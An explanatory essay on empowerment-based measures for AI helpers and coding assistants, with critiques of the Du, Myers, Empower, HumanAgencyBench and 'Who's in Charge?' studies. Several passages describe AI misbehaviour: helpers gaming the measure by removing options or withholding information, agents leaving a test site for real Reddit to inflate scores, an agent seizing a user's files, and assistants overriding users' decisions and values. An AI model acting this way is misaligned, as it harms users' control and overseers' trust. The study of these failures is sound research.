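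Immediate choice is the entropy of the recipient's policy, so it is high when the recipient could easily do any of several things next. The recipient may have many good options, but it may also have no idea what to do, or nothing it can do may make any difference.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational recipient with $\beta = 5$ stands at a fork. The left path leads to an apple worth 1, and the right path leads to an empty room. The recipient goes left with probability about 0.99, so its immediate choice is 0.06 bits. If the helper takes the apple away, both paths are worth 0 and the recipient is equally likely to take either. Its immediate choice rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two actions, so a helper that maximised immediate choice would take the apple away.

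Entropic choice has the same weakness over longer horizons, because it also depends on where the recipient tends to go. Someone who walks straight to an apple and stays there has a predictable future, however many other places they could have visited. Discrete choice avoids this by counting every place the recipient could reach. But it weights the apple and an empty cell equally, so it has the corkscrew problem instead.

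The tag game suits immediate choice well. A cornered recipient usually has one good escape route and takes it, so its policy has low entropy. A recipient with no pursuer nearby can move in any direction without much risk. It can avoid being caught from many positions, so it is less predictable when it is safer. This would be less true of a recipient that had to reach a particular exit.

The foraging result is harder to explain, because that recipient has particular goals. One possible reason is that it had learned to forage with a cooperative partner. Next to a partner that moves at random, it may keep waiting at the same apple for help that never comes, which would make its behaviour very predictable. Its policy was frozen, so it couldn't learn to stop waiting. A recipient that stopped waiting and wandered about would have a higher immediate choice but still get no apples.

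Giving the recipient information can also lower the measure. Suppose the recipient at the fork doesn't know which way the apple is and picks a direction at random. Its immediate choice is 1 bit. If the helper puts up a sign pointing left, the recipient will almost certainly go left and get the apple, and its immediate choice falls to 0.06 bits. A helper trained on this measure would therefore have a reason not to put up the sign. None of the experiments tests this, because the recipients' policies were fixed and the helpers had no information to give them.

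## Increasing a person's control over outcomes

A helper rewarded for variety in the recipient's next action can increase its reward by taking away the one thing the recipient wants. *Empowerment* avoids this by measuring what the recipient could bring about, regardless of what it is inclined to do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005 to motivate an artificial agent acting on its own behalf, and later researchers used it to train agents that help others.

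### Channel capacity

In communication theory, a channel turns an input into an output, possibly with errors. Its *capacity* is the most information that the output can carry about the input. In *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani treat an agent's actions as the input and what it senses later as the output. Du and colleagues use the state after $T$ steps as the output, which gives

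$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T)} I(A_1,\dots,A_T;\, S_T \mid s)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the actions determine the final state, and the maximum runs over every way of choosing the actions.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the recipient can reach. A recipient that can reach four cells has 2 bits of empowerment, and if the helper opens a door to four more, it has 3 bits. On the sliding floor it has 0 bits, no matter how much its final position varies, because its actions don't change the probability of ending up in any given position.

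Chance can also weaken the recipient's influence without removing it. When the faulty door jams half the time, a recipient that steps forward half the time has 0.31 bits of influence over its next position. Stepping forward 40 percent of the time would give it the maximum influence, 0.32 bits. That maximum is its empowerment, regardless of how often it actually steps forward.

The recipient's habits therefore don't affect its empowerment. At the fork between the apple and the empty room, the recipient can go either way, so its empowerment over one step is 1 bit with or without the apple. The helper has no reason to take the apple away or to bring one.

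In this definition, the recipient commits to all its actions before seeing any results. Suppose a lamp has two buttons, only one of which works, and an indicator shows which one just before the recipient has to press. If the recipient had to choose in advance, pressing a button would light the lamp half the time, and its empowerment would again be 0.32 bits. Its empowerment rises to 1 bit if it can look at the indicator first. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a *closed-loop* version, in which each action can depend on what has happened so far.

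### Adding empowerment to the helper's reward

Du and colleagues' method, *Assistance via Empowerment*, adds a term to the helper's reward:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ is the helper's state and $s_h$ is the person's state. The original reward covers duties that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight given to the person's empowerment.

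In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer the person's goal mistakenly picks door B. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as C. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens B and C. Opening A or D as well would not increase empowerment, because neither lets the person reach anywhere new.

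The added term also affects how the robot helps. If heavy objects block a corridor, a robot could carry the person to the other end or move the objects. Du and colleagues want it to move the objects so that the person can get there on their own.

Calculating channel capacity takes too long for a helper that must learn alongside a live person in a continuous environment. An earlier method, from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), simulates a sample of action sequences and counts the different states they lead to. Counting doesn't work when positions vary continuously, because almost every simulation ends in a slightly different state. Du and colleagues therefore simulate random actions and use the variance of the end states instead of a count.

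This substitute is fast to compute but crude. A person who can reach either of two spots ten metres apart has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance in position of 25, while one who can reach any of eight spots in a row, a metre apart, has 3 bits but a variance of only 5.25. Variance also includes differences caused by chance, so the sliding floor would score well. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes the noise is weak and the same everywhere.

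### Blocks on a grid

One experiment compared empowerment with goal inference on a small grid, where a simulated person walks straight towards a goal but can't move the heavy blocks in the way. The helper sees the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it can push a block into any free neighbouring cell. In one set-up, the person starts in the centre with a block on each side. In the other, two blocks trap the person in a corner. A trial fails if the person hasn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

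The goal-inferring helper had a list of possible goals, which contained either two goals or every cell on the grid. It updated each goal's probability every time the person acted.

| Helper | Success from centre | Mean steps | Success from corner | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers goal, short list that includes it | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Infers goal, short list without it | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
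| Infers goal, long list | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Maximises the variance substitute | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

Goal inference worked better when the list was short and correct. Otherwise, empowerment was more reliable but slower. The long list's average of 2.27 steps looks fast only because it excludes failed trials.

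The failures came from a deadlock. A helper that was mistaken or unsure about the person's goal sometimes pushed a block onto it. The person walked up to the block and waited. Because they had stopped moving, the helper learned nothing more about their goal and left the block in place. A helper that maximised empowerment would have moved the block, because the person could then reach another cell. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods for this reason.

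The deadlock is partly due to the design of this particular goal-inferring helper. When a person walks up to a block and stops, that is strong evidence of where they want to be. A helper with a model of waiting could use that evidence, provided the cell was on its list of possible goals. One that planned ahead, as in an assistance game, would also have a reason not to push a block onto a likely goal. The experiment shows that empowerment avoids a real failure, but not that goal inference always leads to it.

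### A copilot for a difficult game

Du and colleagues then tested the variance substitute with real people playing Lunar Lander. The player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags, which most people find extremely hard. A *copilot*, a program that shares the controls, could overrule the player's commands. It received the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 commands, but not the flags' location.

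Both copilots received a reward for successful landings, and one also received a small bonus for the variance of end positions in ten random simulations. The study therefore tested empowerment as an addition to a reward for success, even though the copilot never saw the goal.

Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. On average they landed successfully in 17 percent of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the one trained with the bonus, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow the craft down and steady it. This gives the player more influence, since a craft tumbling towards the ground will crash whatever the player does.

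Results were more mixed with simulated players. The bonus raised successful landings from 8.5 to 30.7 percent for a player that pressed the wrong button 30 percent of the time, but made almost no difference for one that tended to repeat the previous command.

The bonus's effect on people's sense of control is less clear. They rated their control of the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Participants' comments suggest that the bonus made the craft steadier but gave them less sideways control. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered without landing.

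### Effective empowerment

Channel capacity can include influence that a real person will never use, such as the ability to open exits that each require pressing one particular button among an enormous number.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues use *effective empowerment* instead, which takes the recipient's behaviour as it is. With $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ as the policies of the recipient and the helper, it is

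$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t^H$ is the recipient's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is the state after a random number of further steps. The count stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the state is about ten steps ahead on average. The formula does not maximise over the recipient's behaviour, and the helper can estimate the quantity from what the recipient actually does.

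Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the original measure *potential* empowerment and use a hiker to show how it differs from effective empowerment. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak, from which many trails lead down, and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment walks down the trails. They define both measures for whole ways of behaving, which they call skills, rather than for single actions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a study of how helping one person affects others, uses "effective empowerment" differently, to mean what an agent could reach even if it chooses not to.

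In Myers and colleagues' version, a recipient that always takes the same action in some state has zero effective empowerment there, however many other actions are available. This is because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the action:

$$I(a_t^H;\, s^+ \mid s_t) \le H(a_t^H \mid s_t)$$

Suppose the recipient always walks straight at the door on its way to the apple. The recipient's effective empowerment in front of the door is zero whether the door is open or shut, so the helper gets no immediate reward for opening it. The helper could still get a reward later if the recipient's behaviour became more varied on the other side.

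Effective empowerment ignores influence the recipient will never use, but it has the same problem as immediate choice. The helper can raise the recipient's effective empowerment over one step by taking away the apple at the fork, because the recipient's next action then becomes unpredictable. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this link between unpredictability and effective empowerment by having a language model write the predictable parts of a person's code and leave the rest to them.

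Effective empowerment works better if it pools many goals. If half of all recipients at the fork always go left and the other half always go right, a helper that can't tell them apart sees each action half the time, so effective empowerment is 1 bit. Myers and colleagues' theory allows this pooling, since its different reward functions may belong to different people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if people pursue their goals without any randomness, all of this information is about which goal they have. Effective empowerment is then zero for a single recipient with one settled goal.

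### Learning the reward from experience

To calculate effective empowerment directly, the helper would need to know the recipient's policy. Myers and colleagues instead estimate it with three *representations*, lists of numbers that a neural network learns to compute:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ describes the current state together with both players' actions.
- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ leaves out the recipient's action.
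- $\psi(g)$ describes a possible later state $g$.

They call these successor representations because they encode which states tend to follow. The network learns them by comparison. From recorded play, it gets a moment, a state that really came later, and several states that came after other moments. It adjusts the numbers so that multiplying $\phi$ by $\psi$ gives a high result for the real later state and low results for the others, and does the same for $\phi'$. Once it has learned this well, the difference between the two products is, apart from a constant,

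$$\big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H) - \phi'(s,a^R)\big)^{\!\top} \psi(g) \approx \log \frac{P(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(g \mid s, a^R)}$$

This is the helper's reward. It is high when the recipient's action made the later state more likely than it would otherwise have been.

Suppose a recipient at an open door steps forward half the time. If it steps forward, it is later beyond the door with probability 0.8, and if it stays put, with probability 0.2, so the overall probability is 0.5. When it steps forward, the helper's reward is $\log_2(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.68$ bits if the recipient is later beyond the door and $\log_2(0.2/0.5) \approx -1.32$ bits if it is not. The average reward is 0.28 bits. If the door is shut, stepping forward changes nothing and the reward is zero.

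Both $\phi$ and $\phi'$ include the helper's action, which keeps the helper's influence out of the reward. Leaving out the action made learning much harder on the block grid, especially with many blocks. The helper also has to plan ahead; a helper that maximised only the immediate reward did far worse.

On the original grid with two blocks, the new method eventually matched Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did significantly better than the older method, which did worse than a helper that moved at random.

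The harder test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players played the role of the person.

| Kitchen | Successor representations | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

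The new method scored highest in every kitchen, but its lead over the other two methods is misleading. In the cramped room, random actions easily beat those two methods, so most of the score there probably came from the simulated person cooking with little hindrance. The new method beat random actions by 22 points in the cramped room, 13 in the kitchen with asymmetric advantages and 2 in the ring. These are real improvements, but much smaller than the gap between 91 and 5.

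In the ring, the helper waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. This increased the effect of the person's action. A helper that aimed only to finish dishes might have gone to the fuller pot.

Myers and colleagues didn't test the method with real people. The helper also has to see the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them, which might require a lot of patience from a real cook.

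Estimating empowerment is still difficult. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) compared four existing methods for estimating it from recorded data. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, one captured only broad trends, one failed, and one produced virtually unbounded values.

### Does more empowerment mean more reward?

Myers and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects effective empowerment to what the person wants. It assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and says that, if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1,

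$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J}(\pi_H)$$

Here $e$ is about 2.718, and $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. Information is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. With $\beta = 1$, effective empowerment of 0.01 nats guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and 0.04 nats guarantees at least 0.54.

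The theorem gives a minimum for the reward, so a helper that increases empowerment raises this minimum but may lower the actual reward. For example, a helper that guarantees a reward of 0.27 might deliver 0.9, while one that guarantees 0.54 might deliver 0.6. The reward is also an average over possible reward functions, so a particular person could do badly.

One assumption is that rewards are distributed uniformly over the states, so each state is equally likely to be valuable. People may want some states far more often than others, such as being in the only room that has a toilet. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would need a correction that favours the states people are likely to value. To make that correction, the designer would need to know something about people's goals, which the method was meant to avoid.

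The other assumption is that every state remains reachable under some behaviour of the helper and the person. This is reasonable on the block grid, where the helper can always undo a push. It fails if the lander crashes or somebody eats the last apple, unless the environment resets. The assumption therefore rules out permanent mistakes, which include some of the worst a helper can make.

The long horizon also weakens the guarantee. If every state remains reachable, one action hardly affects where the person will be far enough into the future. In the proof, the action gives information about the distant future only through what it reveals about the person's reward function. If the person has only one possible reward function, the action reveals nothing about it, and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. The theorem doesn't give a minimum value for $\gamma$, and the grid experiments used $\gamma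 = 0.9$.

One step of the published proof also fails in general. It bounds the information in the person's actions about their reward function by $(\beta \bar{Q}/e)^2$ nats, where $\bar{Q}$ is the average value of the actions they take. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that two reward functions are equally likely. Two actions are worth 1 and 0 under the first function, and 0 and 1 under the second. The person takes the better action 73 percent of the time, so their choice carries 0.11 nats of information, which exceeds the bound of 0.07. The theorem might still hold under its own assumptions, but proving it would require a different argument.

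*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a related result for potential empowerment and an agent acting alone. If the number of states is finite and the distribution of rewards favours no part of the environment, an agent's empowerment guarantees at least a certain ability to adapt to a new reward function. Ji and colleagues also prove that this guarantee can fail completely if some rewards are more likely than others. In continuous environments, an agent can have unlimited empowerment but almost no ability to adapt. For example, someone who can set a dial to any of a billion positions within one millimetre has about 30 bits of empowerment, but the exact position may make no difference to anything they want.

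### Control over things that do not matter

A helper can maximise empowerment by making every goal unattainable. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and the helper chooses what the person's controls do.

| What the controls do | Possible sequences of outcomes | Empowerment | Goals the person can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip any of seven irrelevant switches | $8^3 = 512$ | 9 bits | None |
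| Move to any of the four goals | $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ | 3.70 bits | All four |

With the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing, so they have eight options at each of the three steps. With the goals, they can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or none at all. A helper that maximises empowerment gives the person the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that the AI model Claude carried out their derivations, but this example is small enough to check by hand.

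Effective empowerment gives a better answer here if the person ignores the switches, because unused controls add nothing to the measure. But a person who couldn't reach any goal might start playing with the switches, and the helper would get a reward for that.

Neither measure can detect when the controls do the wrong thing. Suppose a drinks machine gives tea for the left button and coffee for the right, and the helper swaps the drinks without telling anyone. Until people notice, they get the drink they didn't want, but both measures stay the same because the buttons still determine the drink just as precisely.

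These examples are extreme. In 50,000 randomly generated states in which every outcome was a possible goal, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment and the ability to attain goals tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean identical rankings). Empowerment is therefore a reasonable guide when the helper can affect only things that matter to people, but it may not be when the environment contains many things that don't matter to them.

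One remedy is to limit which outcomes count. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, did this for agents that increase their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game. The researchers counted only control over the agent's inventory, because an agent rewarded for control over its health might learn to make itself ill. The agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. Someone designing a helper this way would have to decide which parts of a person's life to count.

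*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* replaces channel capacity with a measure based on possible goals. If $C_g$ is the probability that the person would attain goal $g$ if they pursued it, reduced for delay, their power is

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

With the four goals above and no reduction for delay, the person has 2 bits if they can reach all four for certain, and the switches add nothing. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options, so two goals the person is certain to reach give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50 percent chance each give 0. A swapped drinks machine also scores badly as long as people don't know about the swap.

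The helper can help without working out which goal the person has, but it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one. If the list includes making tea and making coffee but not filling a hot-water bottle, the helper gets no credit for making that possible.

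## Language-model assistants that leave decisions to the user

Programmers who use an AI coding assistant often accept a long block of code and then have to fix the part based on a wrong guess about what they wanted. The assistant could ask first, but questions interrupt their work. Empower, the method in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, teaches an assistant to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make, without ever estimating which program they want.

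### Where a suggestion ends

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To train an assistant, the researchers take a finished program and cut it at a random point. A language model then works through the rest of the program and multiplies together the probabilities it gives to the tokens that really come next. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold, and then to stop. In symbols, the length of the stretch is

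$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program up to the cut, $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's probability for the next $i$ tokens, and $\eta$ sets the threshold. With $\eta = 1$ the product has to stay above $2^{-1} = 0.5$.

| Token | Probability | Product so far | In the suggestion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
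| Second | 0.9 | 0.855 | Yes |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.684 | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.205 | No |

The suggestion ends after the third token. At the fourth, the program could plausibly go several ways, so the programmer writes it.

The result depends heavily on $\eta$. The researchers set it to 0.32 with simulated programmers, which puts the threshold at 0.80 and would end this suggestion after two tokens. With real people they set it to 4, which lowers the threshold to 0.06, so the assistant would write all four tokens, including the one with a probability of only 0.3. Because the probabilities multiply, a suggestion can also end where there is no decision to make. If every token has a probability of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5, the assistant stops after 13 tokens.

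The model that estimates predictability receives the code but not the problem the programmer is solving. This precaution is sensible because a model given the problem could predict much of the solution, and the assistant would then learn to write it.

### Simulated programmers and real ones

Gemma-3-27B-it, a language model, wrote the training programs in its attempts at 4,138 competition problems. The same model then played the programmer on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In each round it accepted or rejected an assistant's suggestion and added up to ten tokens of its own. Three smaller models served as assistants, and the table gives the share of problems solved with each.

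| Assistant | Empower | Trained to write 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

Success was 93 to 151 percent higher than with the assistants trained to write a fixed 20 tokens. The original abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* gives an average increase of 192 percent, which doesn't follow from the paper's tables. An increase of about that size appears only once, where the Llama assistant helped a different simulated programmer, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the figure.

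The assistants trained on fixed lengths were also weak baselines. With the Llama-3.3-70B programmer, the best untrained assistant beat all of them, and Empower's lead over the strongest baseline ranged from 10 percent, which is within the margin of error, to 66 percent. The tables don't include results for the simulated programmers with no assistant, so some of Empower's advantage may come from interfering less, as in the cramped kitchen in Overcooked.

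Eighteen people then tried two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as assistants. One had Empower training, and the other, Base-20, had no extra training and could write at most 20 tokens at a time. Each participant worked on a small Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then with each assistant for 15 minutes, without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Empower | Base-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy it more | 78% | 22% |
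| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower made 38 percent fewer suggestions, people accepted them at a 31 percent higher rate, and they later deleted 26 percent fewer characters from each one they accepted. Of the 18 participants, 14 preferred Empower, a statistically significant majority (p = 0.015). A smaller majority, 61 percent, found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference wasn't significant.

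It is less clear that Empower stopped in the right places. Its suggestions were about half as long as Base-20's, so there was less to delete. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22 percent of what they accepted from Empower and only 16 percent of what they accepted from Base-20. People may have liked Empower simply because it wrote less, and testing Base-20 with a ten-token limit would have helped to check this. The researchers report which assistant people preferred and how they edited the suggestions, but not whether people got further with the problem when using Empower.

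### Predictable but important

Entropy limits effective empowerment, so a programmer has little empowerment over a predictable next token and loses little when the assistant writes that token. But an unpredictable token doesn't necessarily give the programmer much empowerment, since it may not affect anything the programmer cares about.

The method looks only one step ahead, to the program just after the next token. That program always contains the token, so the mutual information equals the entropy and the method measures only unpredictability.

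Suppose the next token is the name of a variable, and eight names are equally likely. The entropy is 3 bits, although the program will run identically under any of them. A few lines later, the code must specify whether free delivery applies to orders *over* £50 or *from* £50. If the model gives *over* a probability of 0.95, the entropy is only 0.29 bits. Because the assistant defers when entropy is high, it leaves the variable name to the programmer and decides the shop's delivery policy itself. Looking further ahead wouldn't fix this, because the variable name stays in the text too. The measure would have to depend on what the program does.

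The method also assumes that the language model's probabilities match those of the particular programmer. They are closer to those of programmers in general, so programmers who want something unusual are the most likely to have the assistant write more common code instead.

The method also estimates entropy from a single program, which is a further approximation. Suppose there are two ways to sort a list, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and $\eta$ is 1. If the training program uses the more common way, the surprise is 0.51 bits and the assistant learns to write straight through the choice. If the program uses the other way, the surprise is 1.74 bits and the assistant learns to stop at the same choice.

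The rule does not account for how much a mistake would matter, although the value of asking a question depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. This omission does limited harm in a code editor, where the programmer sees each suggestion before accepting it and can reject a wrong delivery rule if they notice it.

### When an agent writes the whole program

Programmers now often hand entire tasks to coding agents. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. An agent working alone can't leave the next token to the programmer, because the programmer isn't typing. The agent would make almost no progress if it stopped at every unpredictable token, but without any stops it would make hundreds of choices that the programmer might not see.

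New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent, according to a summary of Anthropic's usage data reposted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often as people stopped it. The data don't show whether those pauses came at decisions the user cared about.

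An assistant can keep such decisions visible by writing them down separately from the code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that keeps an editable list of the programmer's design decisions, each tied to a specification of how the code should behave. In such a list, the delivery rule would be an entry the shop's programmer could find and change.

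Not every programmer wants to make the decisions first, though. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) deliberately gives vague requests for visual work, watches the agent build something, and then adjusts it. Like the sweater shoppers, this developer needs examples before having a preference, so an agent that left every open choice to the user would be less useful. People also keep control by not delegating. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51 percent of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

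### The agent's own empowerment

Researchers can measure an agent's control over its environment in the same way as a person's. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use transcripts of what an agent did and saw to estimate how much its actions reveal about later states. They first convert the text to lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation count as nearly the same state. They then estimate effective empowerment much as Myers and colleagues did. They want a measure of general ability that doesn't need a set of test tasks with known goals.

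In text versions of two simple puzzles, where Song and colleagues could calculate empowerment exactly, their estimates closely followed the true values, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. On simulated websites, agents with more empowerment tended to earn more reward in three of four settings. The exception was shopping, where they suggest the difficulty was reasoning about prices, not reaching the right page.

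High scores sometimes came from useless behaviour. One model left the test site for the real Reddit in 40 percent of its runs, which let it reach a wider variety of pages while failing its tasks. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, which the measure counted as influence.

The measure did pick out an agent gaining access. Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a website and left the agent to find them. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but these estimates can.) A monitor could use such jumps to detect an agent acquiring privileges that nobody had listed in advance.

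The score does not measure whether the user gained anything. An agent that moves a user's files to an account only the agent can open increases its own control and reduces the user's. To detect the user's loss, a monitor would also have to estimate the effect of the user's actions.

### Do deployed assistants leave decisions to people?

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support a person's ability to shape their own future. GPT-4.1 wrote and checked 500 simulated user messages for each behaviour. Another model, o3, graded each reply by deducting points from ten.

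| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
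| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

When the simulated user asked for a life decision, models typically hesitated and then recommended one anyway. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent on leaving such decisions to the user, compared with 26.1 percent for OpenAI's and 17.8 percent for xAI's. But Anthropic's models scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 percent, which means they were more likely than other models to steer users away from unusual values. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent on social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 percent.

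The scores depend on a contestable view of what supports agency. Someone who says they are too stressed to make a decision and asks the assistant to make it has arguably exercised control by delegating. When 468 people graded a sample of the replies, their agreement with one another was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The grading model's agreement with their average was 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. Each test is also only a single message, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

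Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead studied 1.5 million real conversations from one week of Claude.ai in December 2025. One Claude model removed conversations with negligible risk, and a stronger one rated the rest for three dangers: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgments, or hand over decisions that depend on their own values. They call these dangers "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what happened later.

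Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports a rate of about 1 in 6,000 for severe cases involving decisions and actions. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those on software development, the only area in which anyone has tested Empower.

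In the relationship conversations, some users asked for the exact wording of messages and sent them unchanged. Empower's approach might help because a sentence about how someone feels could say many different things, so the assistant would tend to stop before writing it. But it might instead write the conventional sentence, which is easy to predict and may not be what the person means.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. They found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018 percent of conversations and adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent. These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message don't return to the same conversation to say so.

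The ratings are fairly coarse, with only four levels. The model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but a "moderate" rating counts as close whether the human chose "mild" or "severe". Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which supplied both the conversations and the models that rated them. Anthropic acknowledges that when laboratories publish analyses, they often answer their own questions rather than those of outside researchers.

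Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. An assistant trained on approval could therefore learn to take over decisions that people would later wish they had made themselves. For the same reason, the 78 percent preference for Empower does not show that participants' programs reflected more of their own decisions, which the study did not check.

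## When more options make help worse

Achieving a goal often means giving up options. A programmer who finishes a program gives up the other programs they could have written from the same first line. People take one job and turn down the others, or spend their savings on a boat. A helper that measures its success by how many options the recipient has will count each of these as a loss.

### Goals that use options up

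The game Lunar Lander, in which a copilot helped people to land a craft, is a simple case. Suppose a craft in flight can reach any of eight positions over the next few seconds. The pilot then has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of empowerment. Once the craft is on the ground with its engines off, the pilot's commands no longer change anything, so the pilot has 0 bits. A copilot that maximises only empowerment will therefore keep the craft in the air, even when the pilot wants to land.

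Adding a reward for landing helps only if the designer gets the weights right. If landing earns 1 point and each bit of empowerment earns $c$ points per step, then hovering forever with 3 bits of empowerment is worth $3c/0.1 = 30c$ at a discount factor of 0.9. Landing is better only if $c$ is below about 0.033. At a discount factor of 0.99, that limit falls to about 0.0033.

Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, which landed successfully most often at 0.001. Choosing the weight this way depended on knowing that the pilots wanted to land.

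In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues call this kind of conflict perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. They give the example of a family that has far fewer choices about where to go on holiday after having a child. Nobody wants a helper that obstructs the family for that reason. A child also brings new options, but few parents decide whether to have one by counting options.

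### Binding a later self

Sometimes a person wants to lose an option. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) describes asking for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late film. He would even pay extra for a room with the set disconnected. On another trip, he might check that the room has a television for the same reason. A helper that correctly predicts he will want to watch the film still can't tell from that alone which room to book.

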